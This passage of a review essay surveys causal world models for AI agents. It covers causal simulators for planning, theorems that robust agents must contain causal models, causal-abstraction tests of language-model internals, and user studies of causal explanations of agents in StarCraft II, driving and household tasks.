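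Gkountouras and colleagues report that this beats language-model reasoners, especially on longer plans. That comparison shows the value of having a simulator of the specific environment, but it is weaker evidence about whether the simulator needs to be causal.

Song and Cai come closer to testing this. Their system, CausalCompose, looks for repeated patterns in which an action in one part of an environment precedes a change in another, and uses the resulting graph to check a language model's plans. It completed 49.6% of 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, compared with 37.3% for a model of event sequences and 41.8% for no world model. But an agent given the true causal graph completed only 42.5%. In a customer-service test, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of an agent with the true graph from 45% to 75%. A correct graph seems to help a language model little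 unless the prompt also makes clear when the graph is relevant.

Another weakness of CausalCompose is that it treats the agent's own actions as interventions. If a hidden factor influences both an action and a later change, the change will follow the action as reliably as if the action had caused it, and the system will add an arrow that doesn't exist. Its theorem on recovering the graph bounds only the chance of missing a true arrow, so it doesn't limit how likely this error is.

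### Whether the structure has to be explicit

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, proposes a test of whether simulators need explicit structure. Researchers would train simulators with one undivided hidden state and simulators with object or causal structure, using equal compute for each, and then test both on kinds of intervention absent from training. If the undivided simulators did as well, the case for structure would be overstated. Kim expects them to handle familiar changes of action but fail on new objects and delayed effects.

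Nobody appears to have run this test in full, but the CausalVAE study allows a rough version because some of its eight simulators use a single undivided state and others use a separate state for each object. Without the causal module, the best undivided simulator scored higher than the best object-based one on chemistry (52.6% against 28.3%) and cubes (39.9% against 30.6%). The best object-based simulator scored higher on gravity (22.5% against 10.5%) and slightly higher on flat shapes.

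Nam and colleagues compared simulators for planning on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block into position. A simulator that divides the image into 196 patches succeeded 91.3% of the time. Causal-JEPA succeeded 88.7% of the time with about 1% as much input, and planned more than eight times as fast. A version with the same object slots that did not hide objects succeeded 76% of the time. Structure made planning faster here but not more successful, and the task involved only the agent's own actions.

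*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) provides the most informative results because it separates the effect of interventional training from the effect of having more data. Resani and Shi save the complete state of a simulated environment, including its random numbers, and run it forward twice, once with the action of interest and once with a reference action such as doing nothing. Everything else is identical, so any difference between the two futures is an effect of the action. The model learns to predict that difference. A control model trains on the same pairs of futures but treats them as separate examples.

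On Push-T, comparing the pairs lowered the error in predicted effects by 28%. In a simulated robot-pushing task, it lowered the error by about 20% when the physics changed, such as when the block became heavier. Models trained this way from the start were over 50% worse at ordinary prediction. Using the comparison only to fine-tune an already trained model avoided this loss of accuracy and still reduced the error in effects by 8–13%. All of these models had an undivided hidden state, so they improved without any explicit causal structure.

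Causal structure can make a model more informative even when its predictions are less accurate. In another experiment, Resani and Shi trained a model to identify which object an action hits in an artificial system of four objects and three irrelevant variables. It was right in 99.95% of cases. A model with no component for this task had less than half the error in predicting effects, so it would look better on prediction error alone, but it could not identify which object the action hit.

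This evidence suggests that a simulator needs data from interventions more than an explicit graph. There are also proofs that a sufficiently capable agent must contain some form of causal model, though not necessarily a readable one. The stronger argument for explicit structure is that people can inspect it and ask questions about a particular object. Paired training has its own limit, because nobody can repeat a drive down a real street with the same noise.

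### Loops, time and changing objects

The SCMs in the earlier cases have a fixed list of variables and no causal loops, and they usually don't model time. They therefore suit data such as hospital records better than scenes such as a busy street.

Feedback is the most familiar difficulty, and probably explains some of the odd results in the T-cell data. Imagine two people talking at neighbouring tables, each raising their voice in response to the other:

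x ← 1 + 0.5y and y ← 1 + 0.5x

Both voices settle at a level of 2. If one person falls silent, so that x = 0, the other's voice drops to 1. We can therefore still use the equations to predict the effect of an intervention, despite the loop. If the coefficient is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the voices settle at 10. If it is 1.1, the equations still have a solution, −10 for both, but the real voices would keep getting louder. An SCM with a loop can thus describe an equilibrium that the system never reaches.

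The usual remedy is to give every variable a time, so that x now affects y a moment later and the loop becomes a chain. Liu et al. and Song and Cai both model change this way. Song and Cai also show that the accumulated error from small mistakes in the equations stays bounded if every eigenvalue of the matrix of direct-effect strengths is smaller than 1 in size. If any is larger, the error can grow without limit. For the two talkers, the eigenvalues are plus and minus the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.9, an error of 0.1 in both equations eventually shifts both voices by 1.

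A causal model that includes time needs a time step, and the wrong step can make the causal graph hard to recover. Resani and Shi simulated six objects in a ring, each affecting the next. When the model observed every stage of an effect's spread, it recovered the arrows almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. When four stages passed between observations, the score fell to 0.337, although ordinary prediction error barely changed. If A affects B and B affects C between two frames, the frames look the same as if A had affected both directly. The model could still learn which objects affect which others within the interval. Resani and Shi therefore propose learning a separate graph for each time scale and requiring the graphs to be consistent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that a robot's sensors take readings at different rates, so a robot may well need several graphs.

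Objects that appear and vanish are also a problem, because an SCM's list of variables is fixed in advance. Object slots only partly solve this, because their number is fixed too. Causal-JEPA had seven slots for the collision videos and four for Push-T, and Do-JEPA's methods for tracing effects between objects need the number of slots beforehand. If more objects enter the scene than there are slots, some have to share a slot or go unrepresented. Kim adds that dividing a scene into objects may fail when the scene is cluttered or contains fluids or soft materials.

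The arrows also change over time, because a moving agent affects a block only while touching it, directly or through another object. Do-JEPA handles this with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current state and control how much influence passes from one slot to another. In a version of Push-T with known variables, the gate distinguished almost perfectly between moments when the agent moved the block and those when it did not. A changing graph is harder to read than a fixed one, but someone could still check which gates were open when a robot made a mistake.

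Prediction errors accumulate over long time spans. On the gravity task in the CausalVAE study, the best simulators picked the right outcome 99% of the time one step ahead, but none exceeded 7% at ten steps, with or without the module. In chemistry, the module made all eight simulators worse at ten steps, and one simulator's accuracy fell from 78% to 25%. Some consequences also depend on something the agent saw long ago. Designers have tried adding searchable memories and spatial maps to handle these cases, and Kim suggests testing them on cues that become relevant only thousands of steps later.

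Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, approach the mismatch through the study of human thought. They argue that human causal reasoning is adapted to a niche that includes people's environment, their goals and the limits on what they can do. For example, someone who has spilled coffee from a mug will expect soup to spill from a bowl they have never used. An SCM of the mug contains no variable for the bowl, so a modeller would have to write new equations or add a rule about containers in general.

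Lange and Kording conclude that machines working in conditions like ours would benefit from similar built-in assumptions. This seems plausible for a kitchen robot, which often encounters new objects of familiar types and has little time to experiment on each. But their conclusion is no reason to replace the T-cell graph, since every sample contains the same eleven molecules.

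## Recovering a causal model from a trained agent

Many trained systems have no separate simulator to inspect. A network may turn a patient's symptoms directly into a treatment, or a camera image directly into a movement. If such a system keeps choosing well when its surroundings change, its choices should reveal something about the causal relationships it has learned. Researchers have tried to recover a readable causal model from these systems by analysing their decisions and by intervening on their internal activations.

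Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent which adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their proof is based on the agent's behaviour and applies whatever its architecture or training.

### What it means to adapt well

Their setting has a set of variables describing the environment, one decision, and a utility, which is a number that scores the outcome. An agent's regret is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best possible one:

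regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

The environment is a causal Bayesian network, which has the same kind of graph as an SCM but gives the probability of each variable's values for each setting of its parents instead of equations with noise. It therefore determines the effects of interventions but not counterfactuals.

The changes in the environment are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, written do(V = f(V)). For example, a local intervention can fix a variable at a constant or raise a temperature by two degrees. A rule such as "make Y equal to X" is not local. It would create a loop in any environment where Y causes X, so people would need to know the graph already to be sure they could apply it. A mixture of interventions is a random choice among several local interventions, with stated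 probabilities.

### The theorems

Richens and Everitt proved three results, which hold for almost all environments that meet their assumptions.

- If we know an agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions, we can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the utility.
- If the agent's regret is at most δ under each of these mixtures, we can work out an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ.
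- Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can calculate the best policy after any such intervention, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

An agent's decisions can thus contain more causal information than passive data. By the causal hierarchy theorem, passive data almost never settle every question about interventions. The result is surprising because the analyst observes only how one variable, the decision, responds, yet can recover causal relations between variables that neither the analyst nor the agent can see.

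### Finding the arrow between two diseases

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who decides whether to prescribe a painkiller to patients who may have disease X or disease Y. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but interventions on them are possible, and the doctor knows which intervention has taken place.

Suppose withholding the drug has a utility of 0 and prescribing it has a utility of −2 + 2X + 4Y. Prescribing it then has a utility of −2 for a patient with neither disease, because of the drug's cost, and 4 for a patient with both.

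Now someone cures disease X in the whole population, do(X = 0). Prescribing is worth an average of

b = −2 + 4 × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

We don't know b, but the doctor stops prescribing, so it must be negative. To find its size, we mix this intervention with one whose value we do know. If every patient had both diseases, prescribing would be worth 4. Let the first intervention happen with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Prescribing is then worth

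q × b + (1 − q) × 4

An optimal doctor prescribes when q is near 0 and withholds when q is near 1. The two decisions are equally good at exactly one value in between, where the doctor's choice flips. If the choice flips at q = 0.8, then 0.8b + 0.8 = 0, so b = −1. Putting b = −1 into the first formula gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.25.

We can do the same after fixing X at 1 and after fixing Y at 0 or 1. When the doctor prescribes after the intervention, the second ingredient of the mixture must make the doctor withhold, as curing both diseases does.

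| Intervention | Mixed with | Choice flips at q | Average value of prescribing | Chance of the other disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | both diseases present | 0.80 | −1.0 | 25% |
| do(X = 1) | both diseases absent | 0.40 | 3.0 | 75% |
| do(Y = 0) | both diseases present | 0.83 | −0.8 | 60% |
| do(Y = 1) | both diseases absent | 0.38 | 3.2 | 60% |

Setting X changes the chance of Y, but setting Y leaves the chance of X at 60%, so the arrow runs from X to Y. The last column contains every probability in the model.

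The direction of the arrow matters to the doctor as well. In the model, 55% of patients have Y when nobody intervenes. A doctor who knew all the passive statistics but believed that Y causes X would expect this figure to stay the same after X is cured. Prescribing would then seem to be worth −2 + 4 × 0.55 = 0.2, so the doctor would keep prescribing and lose an average of 1 per patient.

With more variables, the procedure fixes all but one. The free variable then depends only on its parents, so changing the fixed variables one at a time shows which are its parents. The analyst begins with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards, because more distant variables can affect the decision only through nearer ones. The exhaustive procedure requires four flip points for two yes-or-no variables, as in the table, but 11,264 for 11.

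### Errors from imperfect agents

An agent with some regret may switch at the wrong point. Suppose the doctor will accept a loss of up to 0.1 per patient. In the first row of the table, the doctor may then switch anywhere between q = 0.78 and q = 0.82, which puts the estimated chance of Y between 22% and 28% instead of at exactly 25%. The analyst can be sure of an arrow only if the ranges for two settings of the suspected parent do not overlap. This rule can miss weak arrows, but it does not add false ones.

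Richens and Everitt tested the two-variable procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables joined by an arrow in a random direction, with random probabilities and a random utility. They expressed the regret limit as a percentage of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention. With a limit of 30%, the procedure found the correct direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The error rate seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret.

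The experiment used a program instead of a trained network. The program calculated the better decision, but chose at random between the two whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction procedure tolerates imperfect decisions of this kind, but not that any existing system adapts well enough for the procedure to work.

### How demanding the assumptions are

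The analyst has to know the utility. Suppose we wrongly believed the painkiller was worth 2, instead of 4, to patients with both diseases. From the same flip point of 0.8 we would calculate b = −0.5 and conclude that 37.5% of patients have Y after a cure for X, when the true figure is 25%. For a classifier, the utility may simply be its accuracy. The utility of a household robot or a language model is much harder to write down.

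The analyst also has to supply the list of environment variables, which must include every common cause. The theorems show how to find the arrows and probabilities, but not how to divide the world into variables.

The proofs also assume that the decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility. This is reasonable for a program that labels X-rays, because a label does not change the patient's condition at the time of the X-ray. It is false for a robot, and for the sepsis policies, whose treatments change the patient's next state. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to such cases, since they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

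The most demanding assumption is that the agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable. No real system is likely to meet it fully. An agent that has low regret under fewer interventions may still reveal part of the model, although the theorems do not show which part. The theorems also assume that no single decision is best in every environment, since an agent could otherwise always choose that decision without learning anything.

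The theorems hold for "almost all" environments in the same sense that the causal hierarchy theorem does for SCMs. In one exception, a variable X changes how widely another variable Y varies but not its average, and the utility depends on Y only through its average. X's effect on Y then never changes the best decision, so the arrow from X to Y can't be recovered from any policy. A designer can create such a case on purpose, just as a thermostat produces the cancellations that mislead causal discovery.

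### What follows for real systems

In practice, the theorems limit what training can achieve. If a network must predict a label from some features and stay accurate when either shifts, its training data and built-in assumptions must determine whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Passive data from a single environment usually don't settle the direction, so no choice of architecture can guarantee this robustness from such data alone.

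Current systems may still lack accurate causal models, since a network can score highly on familiar data while relying on correlations that would fail in a new environment. Richens and Everitt also note that rewarding an agent for adapting encourages it to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that it will if one can't be identified from the training data.

The agent does not have to store the model as a graph. The theorems show that its policies contain the same information as the model, meaning that one can be calculated from the other. If the agent retrains in each new environment, some of that information may come from the new data rather than from what it knew beforehand.

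Richens and Everitt hope that people could use this approach to extract an understandable model from a system that controls something they do not yet understand, such as a fusion plasma. However, the people who most need such a model may be the least able to list the relevant variables.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for agents whose actions do change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the complete state and can get from any state to any other. It has to achieve goals with several steps, such as finding an engineer and then raising an alarm, and a goal's depth n is its number of steps. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

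To find the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′, the analyst offers the agent a choice between two goals that both require trying the action repeatedly. The agent achieves the first goal if at most k of the attempts end in s′, and the second if more than k do. Its first move commits it to one of them. If there are 100 attempts and the agent's choice changes as k passes about 35, P must be close to 0.35. The threshold k plays the same role as the mixing proportion in the doctor example.

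The error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a goal depth of 51 and a failure rate of 10%, this gives a maximum error of about 0.105 when P is one half. An agent with a failure rate of 90% would have to handle goals of depth 451 for the same guarantee. When P is 0.01, the maximum error at depth 51 is 0.021, about twice P, so even a good agent may model rare events poorly. The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent's policy can be optimal for goals that concern only the next moment and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

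They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with goal depth at the rate the theorem predicts for better agents.

The recovered transition model gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action, which can leave the direction of causation open. Suppose the state includes both diseases, and X affects Y within a single time step. The model then contains the probabilities of all four combinations at the next step, but as with Raf and Mek in the chain and the fork, these probabilities fit either X causing Y or Y causing X. An agent can plan its own actions perfectly without knowing which is right. The direction matters to it only if somebody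 else intervenes on one of the diseases. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

### Uncertainty and hidden states

Real agents rarely observe the full state of their environment, and many choose partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows for both and requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals. When the agent does observe the full state, its choices still reveal the approximate effects of its actions, but they generally do not reveal counterfactuals or the causal direction between simultaneous variables.

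For environments where part of the state is hidden, Nayebi studies predictions about future observations. An agent's bet on whether an event will happen shows only whether the agent assigns the event a probability above one half. To estimate the probability itself, the analyst has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeats this with different odds. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds and an agent with no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. Nayebi also proves that low regret requires memory. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that cannot tell them apart must do poorly on at least one of them.

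Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that the transition probabilities between the true states can be recovered even if the agent cannot distinguish any of those states. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. After its first move, it can do no better than act at random until it has made enough attempts. It therefore has to know the probability in question to choose the right first move, but nothing else about the environment.

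Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent whose goals refer only to its observations may not need to know the underlying world, and that a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. The proof for randomised agents requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that picks between the two goals by tossing a coin already achieves at least half the best success rate. Analysts applying these theorems to a real system should probably begin with goals that the system can detect it has reached.

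### Swapping activations between two inputs

An agent may have a better model than its choices reveal, for instance if it plans badly. Richens and colleagues accept that methods that examine a network's internal activations might recover the model in such cases. A neural network is already a kind of SCM, since known equations compute each activation from earlier ones, but it has far too many variables to read. Causal abstraction tests whether a much smaller SCM correctly summarises how the network works.

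A post by the Stanford AI Lab explains this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get S, keeps the third separately as w, and then adds S and w. These steps form a small SCM without noise.

1. Run the SCM on 1, 3 and 5. S is 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. S is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Return to the first input and replace its S with the 9 from the second. The SCM now gives 9 + 5 = 14.
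4. Do the same in the network. Run it on both inputs, copy the activation that supposedly represents S from the second run into the first, and let the network finish its calculation.

An output of 14 supports the hypothesis. The swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the SCM predicts. A network can add every set of numbers correctly and still score low on this measure if it calculates the sum differently from the SCM.

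In larger networks, a variable is usually spread over many activations, so distributed alignment search, a widely used method, looks for directions in activation space. It learns a rotation of that space, swaps one or more rotated coordinates between two inputs, and rotates the result back.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to complete sentences with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone, the right name is "Juana". The hypothesised SCM has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second, and uses it to choose the other person. In a fully trained model with 410 million parameters, using a rotation to swap this variable changed the chosen name almost exactly as the SCM predicted.

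Richens and colleagues see a risk of circularity in such tests. A system passes only if it changes its behaviour sensibly when someone changes its internal model of the world. The robust-agents theorem implies that requiring good behaviour under interventions is close to assuming a causal model from the start.

### When the alignment does the work

The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation of the activations, or "alignment map", not only a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if this map is unrestricted, almost any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task. The main conditions are that every layer retains all the information about the input and that every layer can lead to every output. A sufficiently flexible map can then carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network does, by identifying the input from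 the activations, working out what the algorithm would do, and choosing new activations that produce the required output.

This also happened in practice. With flexible nonlinear maps, the name-choosing algorithm fitted Pythia models too small to have learned the task. It even fitted models with random weights, with 100% accuracy on sentences not used to fit the map. Rotations gave a near-perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

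One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues accept that the restriction avoids their theorem, but they point to evidence that some networks store information nonlinearly, which linear maps would miss. They also concede that their proof guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. Untrained networks are a useful control, because if a method finds the algorithm in a network with random weights, finding it in the trained network is not evidence that training put it there.

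*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. It considers a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Suppose that a network has one activation, g, that encodes the subject's gender and has no effect on the verb, and another, v, that makes the verb singular at −1 and plural at +1. A sentence about one man has g = −1 and v = −1, while a sentence about one woman has g = +1 and v = −1.

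We can also describe the same activations with two new coordinates, z1 = g and z2 = v − g. The sentence about the man has z1 = −1 and z2 = 0. If we replace its z1 with the 1 from the sentence about the woman and convert back, we get g = 1 and v = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The change of coordinates makes gender seem to control the verb, although the network never uses gender for that purpose.

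The team found a linear map of this kind for the invented rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They also found one for a much more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 = 91 with the zero carry from another sum should change the answer to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

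Closer inspection suggested that the map had joined two unrelated directions, one that separated sums with a carry from sums without and one that shifted the answer by ten. When the team deleted both, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently did not depend on them. This is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. In the ordinary case of singular and plural subjects, by contrast, the direction that separated the inputs could be aligned with the one that controlled the verb.

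An earlier exchange makes the interpretation less certain. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described swaps that work through directions the network normally ignores, which they called illusions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along such directions. *Parasite Features* examines whether the two directions are causally unrelated in the network's normal operation, rather than relying on ignored directions alone. It gives conditions presented as sufficient for this but no complete definition, so an analyst still has to judge whether a successful swap has uncovered a mechanism or created one.

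## Explaining an agent's choices to people: the StarCraft II study

Even a correct causal model of an agent may be unusable to anyone but the analyst who recovered it, so researchers have to test explanations on people. An early test used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, train units and try to destroy the opponent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built a causal model around an agent that had learned a simplified version of the game, and used it to answer viewers' questions about why the agent did one thing and not another.

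### From the game to an answer

The agent was model-free, meaning it had learned which actions lead to rewards but not how to predict the game's response, so it had no world model to show people. Madumal and colleagues drew a causal graph by hand, with nine variables such as the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and units. Barracks train units, and supply depots raise the number of units a player can have. The arrows eventually lead to the agent's rewards, which come from destroying enemy units and buildings.

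The StarCraft II study uses a variant of an SCM called an action influence model. Unlike in an ordinary SCM, each arrow belongs to one of the agent's four actions, and a variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it. A program fits these equations by regression while the agent trains. Each recorded step updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

The program explains why the agent built a supply depot by following the arrows from the variable the action changes to the rewards. More depots allow more units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. A long chain could overwhelm the reader, so the program keeps only the first and last links.

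Answering "Why not build barracks?" requires a comparison. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings.

1. Find the chain for the actual action, which runs from depots to units to destruction.
2. Find the chain for the alternative, which runs from barracks to units to destruction.
3. Use the fitted equations to work out the conditions under which the agent would have chosen barracks. These match the current state except that there are 3 depots.
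4. Discard everything the two cases have in common. Only the number of depots remains, 1 against 3.

A template turns this into the explanation that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The explanation leaves out the comparison between one depot and three, which is the most informative part of the calculation.

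As in the CausalVAE tests, the program has no noise to infer, because it reads every variable off the current state of the game.

### Testing the answers on 120 people

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and divided them into four equal groups. One group saw the game without explanations. Another was told which relevant variable an action was likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, each a sentence shown with the relevant part of the graph. One of these groups got an abstract version, and the other got a detailed version that added lower-level actions.

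Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask several "why" and "why not" questions about each. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. Four of the predictions required only a causal chain they had already seen, and the other four required combining chains. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

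| Explanation | Average score | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | – |
| Relevant variables | 9.0 | 0.93 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.2 | 0.097 |
| Causal, abstract | 10.9 | 0.006 |

The abstract group correctly predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions, and the group without explanations about 4.2. The abstract group also did significantly better than the group given relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The detailed causal explanations did not significantly improve on either baseline, but they also did not differ significantly from the abstract causal ones, so the extra detail may have done no harm.

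Participants rated the abstract causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but only the sufficiency rating was significantly higher than with no explanation. Participants given the abstract causal explanations predicted the agent better than either baseline group did, but they did not report understanding it significantly better.

None of the four trust measures improved significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may require more interaction, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. If the agent plays badly, a good explanation should reduce trust, so higher trust is a doubtful measure of success.

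### Whether the explanation is true of the agent

The experiment shows that people could use the explanations, but not that the explanations describe how the agent chose its actions. The graph represents how the game responds to actions, and the agent does not use it when choosing. If the agent had only learned to build a depot two minutes into every game, the program could still give the same explanation about destroying enemies, and viewers might predict the next depot correctly until something changed the usual timing.

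Madumal and colleagues checked whether the model could predict the agent's actions. Using linear equations, it predicted them correctly 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. In five standard test environments, the best results ranged from 57% to 86%. This is useful evidence, but a false account of how the agent chooses can also predict familiar behaviour. A more direct test would give the agent three depots and check whether it then builds barracks. Methods for recovering a model from an agent's behaviour or activations are meant to provide this kind of evidence.

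The same team's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), combines the causal chains with a decision tree that represents the agent's policy, which brings the explanation closer to the agent's choices. But people still have to supply the causal graph, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as the approach's shortcoming.

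### Learning the graph from experience

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from recorded play. Each arrow runs from a current variable or action to a variable at the next step, so time determines its direction. Their program draws an arrow between two variables, or between an action and a variable, if they remain dependent after controlling for all the other current variables and actions. It then fits a neural network that weights each cause differently depending on the action, and these weights show which arrows matter for each action.

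In an environment designed to contain misleading correlations, the method classified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. Learning a separate graph for each action gave 97.0%, and using the weights without a causal graph gave 90.0%.

Yu and colleagues also applied the method to a StarCraft II task in which the agent must produce as many soldiers, called marines, as possible. In one example, the agent builds supply depots, raising their number from 7 to 11. The full explanation shows the effects step by step, with barracks increasing from 1 to 6 and marines from 0 to 6. The short version gives only the end result, that building depots leads to six marines four steps later.

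The learned graph had no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues infer that the agent had not experimented enough with building workers to reveal the connection. A reader who knew the game well enough to notice this error could therefore learn something about the agent's experience from it.

In this task the agent also learned its policy from the causal model's predictions, so the explanation draws on a model that shaped the agent's choices, although the policy is still a separate neural network. Yu and colleagues also prove that, if the equations are well trained, removing arrows to make the graph easier to read never improves the accuracy of the model's predictions and can reduce it. They had to choose six variables by hand from the hundreds in the game, and they did not test the explanations on people.

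Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, ran a small study with people. Their method learns how the numbers of different units on both sides affect one another in MicroRTS, a simple strategy game built for research. They state that the resulting graphs are surrogates for the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. They also assume that the chosen variables include every relevant confounder. In a reduced version of the game, the method predicted 86.0% of the agent's actions, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In the simplest environment they tested, the decision tree did better.

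Eight experienced strategy-game players then answered questions about what would happen next. They got all eight right with the causal graph and four of eight without it. Without the graph, they could still look back at earlier moments and see scores for how much each feature had contributed. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as exploratory. They report high trust ratings for the causal graphs but no ratings for the alternative, so the study does not show that the graphs increased trust.

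One expert was confused by a loop in which heavy units and ranged units each reduced the number of the other. The experimenter had to explain that this was a trade-off in what to build. Both arrows in the loop disappeared when Zhang and colleagues required stronger evidence for each arrow in a graph of the whole game. Readers may therefore spend effort interpreting arrows that the data support only weakly.

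### Explanations of driving

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that SCMs are hard to use in traffic because a model that included every relevant influence could become too large to read and might need frequent recomputing as the situation changed. Their system, CEMA, needs only a simulator that can predict how a scene may develop.

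CEMA explains why a self-driving car changed lanes by simulating many ways the drive could have continued from a moment before the change. It compares the car's rewards in simulations with and without the lane change to identify a purpose, such as arriving sooner. It also looks for the actions by other vehicles that best predict the lane change, such as a slower car braking ahead. This step uses correlations across simulations, so an event that merely accompanies the real cause could also rank highly.

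In a user study, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as ones written by other people, and the explanations increased trust. Gyevnar and colleagues also compared the causes CEMA selected with experts' explanations of the same scenes and found that the two agreed. This agreement is better evidence than the ratings that the explanations are correct.

Howard (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, keeps the SCM but adapts it to changing traffic. Special variables let the models of separate vehicles connect and later disconnect. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) uses this kind of model to compare a driver's plans in two versions of a scene and determine whether another driver's action made a difference. Howard tested the inferred links on recorded motorway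 traffic using precision and recall, which measure whether the links are correct but not whether a passenger would understand them.

### Liking an explanation and using it

People may like an explanation that doesn't help them. In *ACTER* (2024), participants saw crashes in a simulated highway task, along with changes to the car's earlier actions that would have led to a different outcome. They rated these counterfactual explanations better on every measure of quality, but the explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

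Explanations can also create false confidence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI model after seeing explanations of it, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. In the StarCraft II study, participants' predictions improved more clearly than their sense of understanding, which is nearly the opposite pattern. Asking people whether they understand an agent is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict what it will do.

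An explanation can be usable without including a graph. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to identify why an agent failed to make coffee in a virtual world. The cause was that someone had moved, removed or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the failure. One group also saw generated images of the scene the agent would have expected in order to act correctly. This group identified the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the other group, and reported more satisfaction and trust and less mental effort.

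The images came from an ordinary neural world model without a causal graph, trained to predict backwards in time. Singh and colleagues made the agent brittle so that it would fail, and each failure had a single visible cause. They did not test whether participants could use what they learned to make the agent succeed.

### Graph size and unfamiliar variables

Studies of everyday decisions give more direct evidence about how people read causal graphs. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, asked people to choose the best action in short scenarios about health, money and other topics. Some saw a full causal diagram, which had 12 variables for each of the everyday topics in the table. Others saw only the part relevant to the question, or no diagram. The share of correct answers was:

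| Experiment | No diagram | Relevant part only | Relevant part plus two variables | Full diagram with relevant part highlighted | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 68% | 84% | – | – | 68% |
| Twelve everyday topics | 59% | 73% | – | – | 60% |
| Same topics, with highlighting | 66% | – | – | 81% | 65% |
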